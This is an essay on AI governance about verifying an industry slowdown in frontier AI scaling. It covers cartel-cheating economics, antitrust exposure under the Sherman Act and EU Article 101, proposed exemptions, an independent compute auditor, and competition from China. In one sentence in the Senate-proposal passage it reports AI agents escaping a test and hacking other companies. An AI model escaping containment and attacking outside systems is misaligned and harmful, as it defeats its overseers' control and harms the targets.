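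Much depends on the threshold. Hot Air reproduces a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 FLOP, when the frontier is about 10^27. At the price Anthropic pays Nscale, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. But raising the threshold to 10^26, as in California, would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Compute alone is evidently a poor way to separate large companies from small ones. A blocking law could use a revenue threshold instead, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, but a small company with a dangerous model would then escape the law.

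Officials could also use the power to punish a company they disliked or help one they favoured. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could shut it down. In a June essay, Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he did not explain how it would work.

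The government can already stop some models without such a law. On June 12, Anthropic halted access to two models because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1. A statute that limited the grounds for blocking and required published reasons might protect companies better than the present arrangement. Requiring court approval would add another safeguard, but the court would have to rule quickly. If a judge took a month, a developer with a site like Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP before the ruling, unless the court temporarily halted the run.

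Penalties might also discourage companies from promising anything. Zvi takes Anthropic's separate SB 53 framework as a sign that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". More generously, a company may want to experiment with its own policy without risking a lawsuit each time it falls short. Either way, the stricter promises will probably go in the document that nobody can enforce.

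The EU partly offsets this by rewarding commitments. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider binding commitments and those made in codes of practice when it sets a fine. Companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI can also expect fewer requests for information, according to Christoph, though Meta still declined to sign. A legal minimum for every frontier developer would also help, because even a company that promised nothing would have to meet it. For promises beyond that minimum, penalizing admitted breaches modestly and false reports severely would leave companies some room to make ambitious ones.

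## Agreements between rivals and competition law

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the AI employees who called for pacing in July said that, because of "intense competitive pressure", no laboratory would slow down by itself. A company may therefore agree to hold back only while its rivals do the same.

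An agreement between rivals to limit scaling has a built-in penalty, because the others return to full speed if one company breaks it. The violator keeps gaining until its rivals react, so how soon they discover the breach matters more than whether they ever discover it, which is what matters most when the penalty is a fine.

### Stigler's secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler examined why cartels' agreements to keep prices high break down. Each member can gain by secretly offering some customers a discount, and the others can punish it only once they notice. They seldom see the discount itself, so they watch for a seller who gains more customers than chance would explain. Stigler thought cartels worked best against buyers who reveal the prices they are offered, such as governments that open sealed bids in public, because the other members then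 learn of any undercutting immediately.

Suppose a secret breach gains an AI developer 10 units of advantage a week until the others find out, and their return to full speed then costs it 60. The breach pays only if:

10 × weeks hidden > 60

It therefore has to stay hidden for more than six weeks. The table assumes that the developer starts just after a report, which gives it the longest time before the next one.

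| Reports | Chance that each one reveals the breach | Average weeks hidden | Gain before discovery | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | 100% | 2 | 20 | −40 |
| Every two weeks | 50% | 4 | 40 | −20 |
| Every two weeks | 25% | 8 | 80 | +20 |
| Quarterly | 100% | 13 | 130 | +70 |
| Quarterly, published six weeks late | 100% | 19 | 190 | +130 |

A report every two weeks that misses half of all breaches makes cheating unprofitable on average, while a quarterly filing that catches every breach does not. But the middle rows assume that each report has an independent chance of catching the breach. If a cluster is missing from the developer's logs, every report may miss it, and reporting more often won't help.

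Most of the differences between AI development and a price cartel make cheating more attractive. When a cartel member offers a discount, its rivals notice because they lose customers. A hidden training run takes no customers from rivals until the company releases the model, so until then they need the reports to detect it.

The weekly gain may also grow, because a better model can speed up the research on its successor. If it rose by 10% each week, the gains would outweigh the losses after just under five weeks instead of six. The violator also keeps its model when the others catch up, so it may lose less from their return to full speed. If it lost only 30 units, it would need to hide the breach for only three weeks.

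Retaliation is also dangerous for the companies that carry it out, if the race is as risky as they believe, so a violator might bet that its rivals would rather complain than start racing again. Carlsmith warns of the opposite problem, in which each side assumes the other will cheat and so cheats first. Frequent reports help with both problems, since rivals can respond to a small breach before anyone has gained much from it.

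### How a false alarm could end an honest agreement

More frequent reports also create more chances for false alarms. Five companies that report every two weeks produce 130 reports a year. If each report has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest company, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 73%, compared with 18% for quarterly reports. If an agreement with reports every two weeks allowed everyone to resume scaling at the first alarm, it would probably collapse within a year even if nobody cheated.

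The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described a similar problem in 1984. In their model, cartel members see only the market price and cannot tell whether it fell because demand was weak or because someone cheated. They respond to low prices with price wars even when everyone is honest, because cheating would otherwise go unpunished. An AI developer that relied on outside estimates could make the same mistake. Epoch AI raised its figure for OpenAI's Abilene site by half in October because it had revised its analysis, but a nervous rival might have taken the increase as a broken promise.

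Frequent checks leave time to confirm an alarm before the others respond. Suppose each alarm led to a second check two weeks later, also with a 1% error rate, and the others could resume only if both checks found a breach. If the errors were independent, the chance of a false accusation would fall to about 1.3% a year. A real breach that both checks caught would stay hidden for at most four weeks, so breaching still wouldn't be worthwhile. With quarterly reports, the second check would come after 26 weeks.

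The second check should use different evidence, such as a site visit after a suspicious job log, because an auditor who rechecks the same log would probably make the same mistake. Rivals could also limit their response to a fixed period and then return to the agreement, as the firms do in Green and Porter's model. This works less well for AI training because a price war produces nothing that lasts, whereas a company that resumes training for six weeks may finish with a new model.

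### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But a few kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without considering the justification. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could put a pact to slow AI development in this category, and that a safety argument would then be unlikely to save it.

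A safety justification might also fail under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient toward an AI pause, since most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not the companies' customers. But few company lawyers would want to risk a case that could take years and end in triple damages.

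The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides on its own whether to slow down, there is no agreement to punish. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead notes that the features that make a pact work (firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating) are also good evidence in court that the pact exists. Promises precise enough for outsiders to check would therefore also help plaintiffs prove an agreement.

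Exchanging compute plans can raise competition concerns even without a pact. If Anthropic told OpenAI how many chips it expected next quarter and how many would serve customers, OpenAI could work out when Anthropic would be short of capacity and raise its own prices then. Until 2023, US agencies had health care guidance, which other industries also followed, describing information exchanges the agencies would not normally challenge. To qualify, a third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each published figure, and none could account for more than a quarter of it.

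AI developers would have struggled to meet those conditions. Data that old would arrive long after the six weeks in the example above. And if the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 had published their combined compute, OpenAI would have accounted for 28% of it.

### Altman's view and the lawsuit

In September, Amodei wrote that the government might need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. But Altman, while welcoming federal safety rules, saw no need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Business Today's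 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that the three were reportedly working on an industry standards body, and that Altman wanted to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements and press reports, not on leaked documents. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was an offer, which his rivals accepted in their replies. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence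 of intent.

The case has an obvious weakness, since executives can praise the same essay without having agreed on anything. None of the public statements sets a common limit on training or a date. The plaintiffs also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Still, a cautious lawyer might respond to the suit by advising executives to say less in public about their rivals' plans, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

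Altman is probably right about the talks as Lehane described them. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, they seemed to be about cooperating on safety rather than agreeing to slow or halt development. Companies can compare ways of monitoring AI agents and still decide separately when to train their next models. But in November OpenAI proposed that developers adopt common limits on capability. Altman's September answer does not cover an agreement on such limits, which would be much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids.

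### What protection exists, and what Congress could add

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and if its members notify the federal authorities in time, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. Three developers could use the Act to set up a joint laboratory for testing ways to monitor AI agents. But it generally does not cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, such as a limit on each company's own training runs. Holland & Knight therefore describes the protection as only partial.

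A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer would be reassuring but would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The authorities are still undecided. Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, reported in September that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. The Justice Department and the FTC have sought public comments on new federal guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead hopes the guidance will explain when a court should apply the rule of reason to a pause.

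Informal support from the White House does not give companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The signatories of the White House Accord should not assume that the president's hosting of the signing would protect them if they added a limit on scaling at one of their regular meetings.

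A statute could protect companies from competition law. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered an amendment that would exempt them when they exchange information to coordinate delays or limits on the development, training or release of AI. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would require the companies to first notify the Attorney General and the FTC of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce that risk. The authorities could still ask a court to stop the companies.

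Read literally, the amendment protects only the exchange of information about a joint delay, so a plaintiff might argue that the delay itself is still illegal. The authorities would have to keep the notices secret, which protects sensitive plans but means the public could learn the terms of the promise only if the companies published them. The amendment does not require anyone to verify that the companies are keeping to the delay.

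A Senate proposal by Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is narrower. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Senators sought to add an exemption of this kind to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Such an exemption would help developers warn one another about incidents like OpenAI's in July, when AI agents escaped a test and hacked other companies, but agreeing on a slower pace would go well beyond sharing warnings.

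Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to order developers to stop at set capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the pending FRONTIER Act as requiring risk plans, incident reports and reviews by independent verification organisations, but not as limiting the pace of development. The reviews could still give rivals information about one another without their having to agree to exchange it.

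Critics see the request for an exemption as self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects in the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that a few commercially aligned companies would be writing the rules for everyone. Such rules could indeed protect established firms, as could a law to block dangerous models. An exemption would be easier to defend if it expired after a year or two, covered only limits the companies had published, and required independent verification.

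### A body that publishes only findings

Companies could each send their compute plans to an independent body instead of to each other. The body would check each company's records and publish one of three findings every two weeks: within its limit, over its limit, or not verified. Rivals could then decide whether to keep limiting their own scaling without learning how many chips anyone had.

Even totals can reveal too much when few companies take part. If only Anthropic and OpenAI joined, and the body reported that the two used a total of 900,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research, Anthropic could subtract its own 400,000 and know that OpenAI used 500,000. The body could avoid this by reporting only whether each company was over its limit. Rivals would still learn when a company was training more than it had promised, but the agreement cannot work without that information.

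The body could also separate the companies' decisions. Each would sign its own contract with the body, choose its own limit, and say publicly that it would reconsider if others exceeded theirs. Felstead considers a direct pact harder to defend than a similar arrangement in which a shared auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses. But that arrangement would not remove the legal risk, because a failed test at one company would still reduce another's output. US courts have also found conspiracies among competitors that coordinated only through a common partner.

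For that reason, the body should do as little as possible on the companies' behalf. It should accept any developer that wants to join, collect nothing about prices or customers, and let each company withdraw after giving notice. If the limits have to match, it would be safer for a government to set them. METR might suit the role because it already has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would have to keep its two teams apart. An evaluator who learned Anthropic's training schedule could easily reveal some of it to OpenAI by accident.

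### The European Union

EU law is, if anything, more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The companies do not have to agree directly. Berger's *Emerging antitrust risks in the expanded use of AI* gives the example of competitors that use the same pricing algorithm, which will probably breach the article, according to European Commission guidelines. Developers that all let one auditor set their pace might face a similar argument.

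In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that the EU will punish companies for agreeing to hold back technology, as well as for fixing prices. AI developers could argue that they would be slowing a dangerous technology, whereas the carmakers held back one that reduced harm.

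The companies could also rely on an exception in Article 101 for agreements that bring technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable, and substantial competition must remain. A six-week delay with a published safety purpose might qualify more easily than an open-ended cap, but the companies would have to explain why they could not achieve the same safety by acting separately.

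The political signals are discouraging. Perlman reports that the EU's competition chief thinks competition in AI reduces risk. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already written much of what Amodei wants into law by August 2025. But the AI Act does not exempt developers from Article 101, so a US waiver would not protect companies that also sell their models in Europe.

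### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading American developers would leave out many others, including American start-ups that could rent the chips and hire the researchers the participants no longer needed. The participants could not safely ask cloud companies to refuse service to these start-ups, because a joint boycott of competitors can also break the Sherman Act. Only a law could bind American companies that refused to join.

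Chinese developers are a harder case, because American law can restrict their access to chips but cannot make them slow down. Axios describes a fear among US companies and officials that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, whose open-weight models (those anyone can download) are closing the gap. How long the participants can hold back depends on their lead and on how much they slow down:

months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (1 − participants' speed as a fraction of outsiders' speed)

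If participants with a six-month lead stopped completely, outsiders would catch up in six months. If the participants continued at half the outsiders' speed, this would take a year, and at 80% it would take two and a half years. Keeping three months of the lead in reserve would halve each of these times.

Amodei, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, claims that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. If Anthropic has doubled its pace, as METR estimates, and outsiders are still moving at the old one, it could give up nearly half its speed without losing ground, which would support his claim. But outsiders may have sped up as well, since they can also use AI for research. A slowdown could also hold back those that train on the answers of American models, because they would have less to copy.

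Measuring the American lead over China is difficult. Anyone can test an open-weight model on the day it comes out, but its developer may already have a better one. If Chinese companies released their models three months after finishing them, and American companies compared those releases with their own unreleased models, a lead that looked like six months would really be three. The participants should decide in advance how they will measure the lead and how small it must become before they may speed up. Otherwise any participant could leave the agreement whenever it wanted and cite Chinese competition as the reason.

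China might also agree to some limits. Amodei makes coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his plan, after coordination among companies in democracies. According to the Los Angeles Times, he thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible agreement, followed by testing before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a full pause. The state newspaper China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, has compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. President Trump, who would have to negotiate any such deal, has called the danger a hoax.
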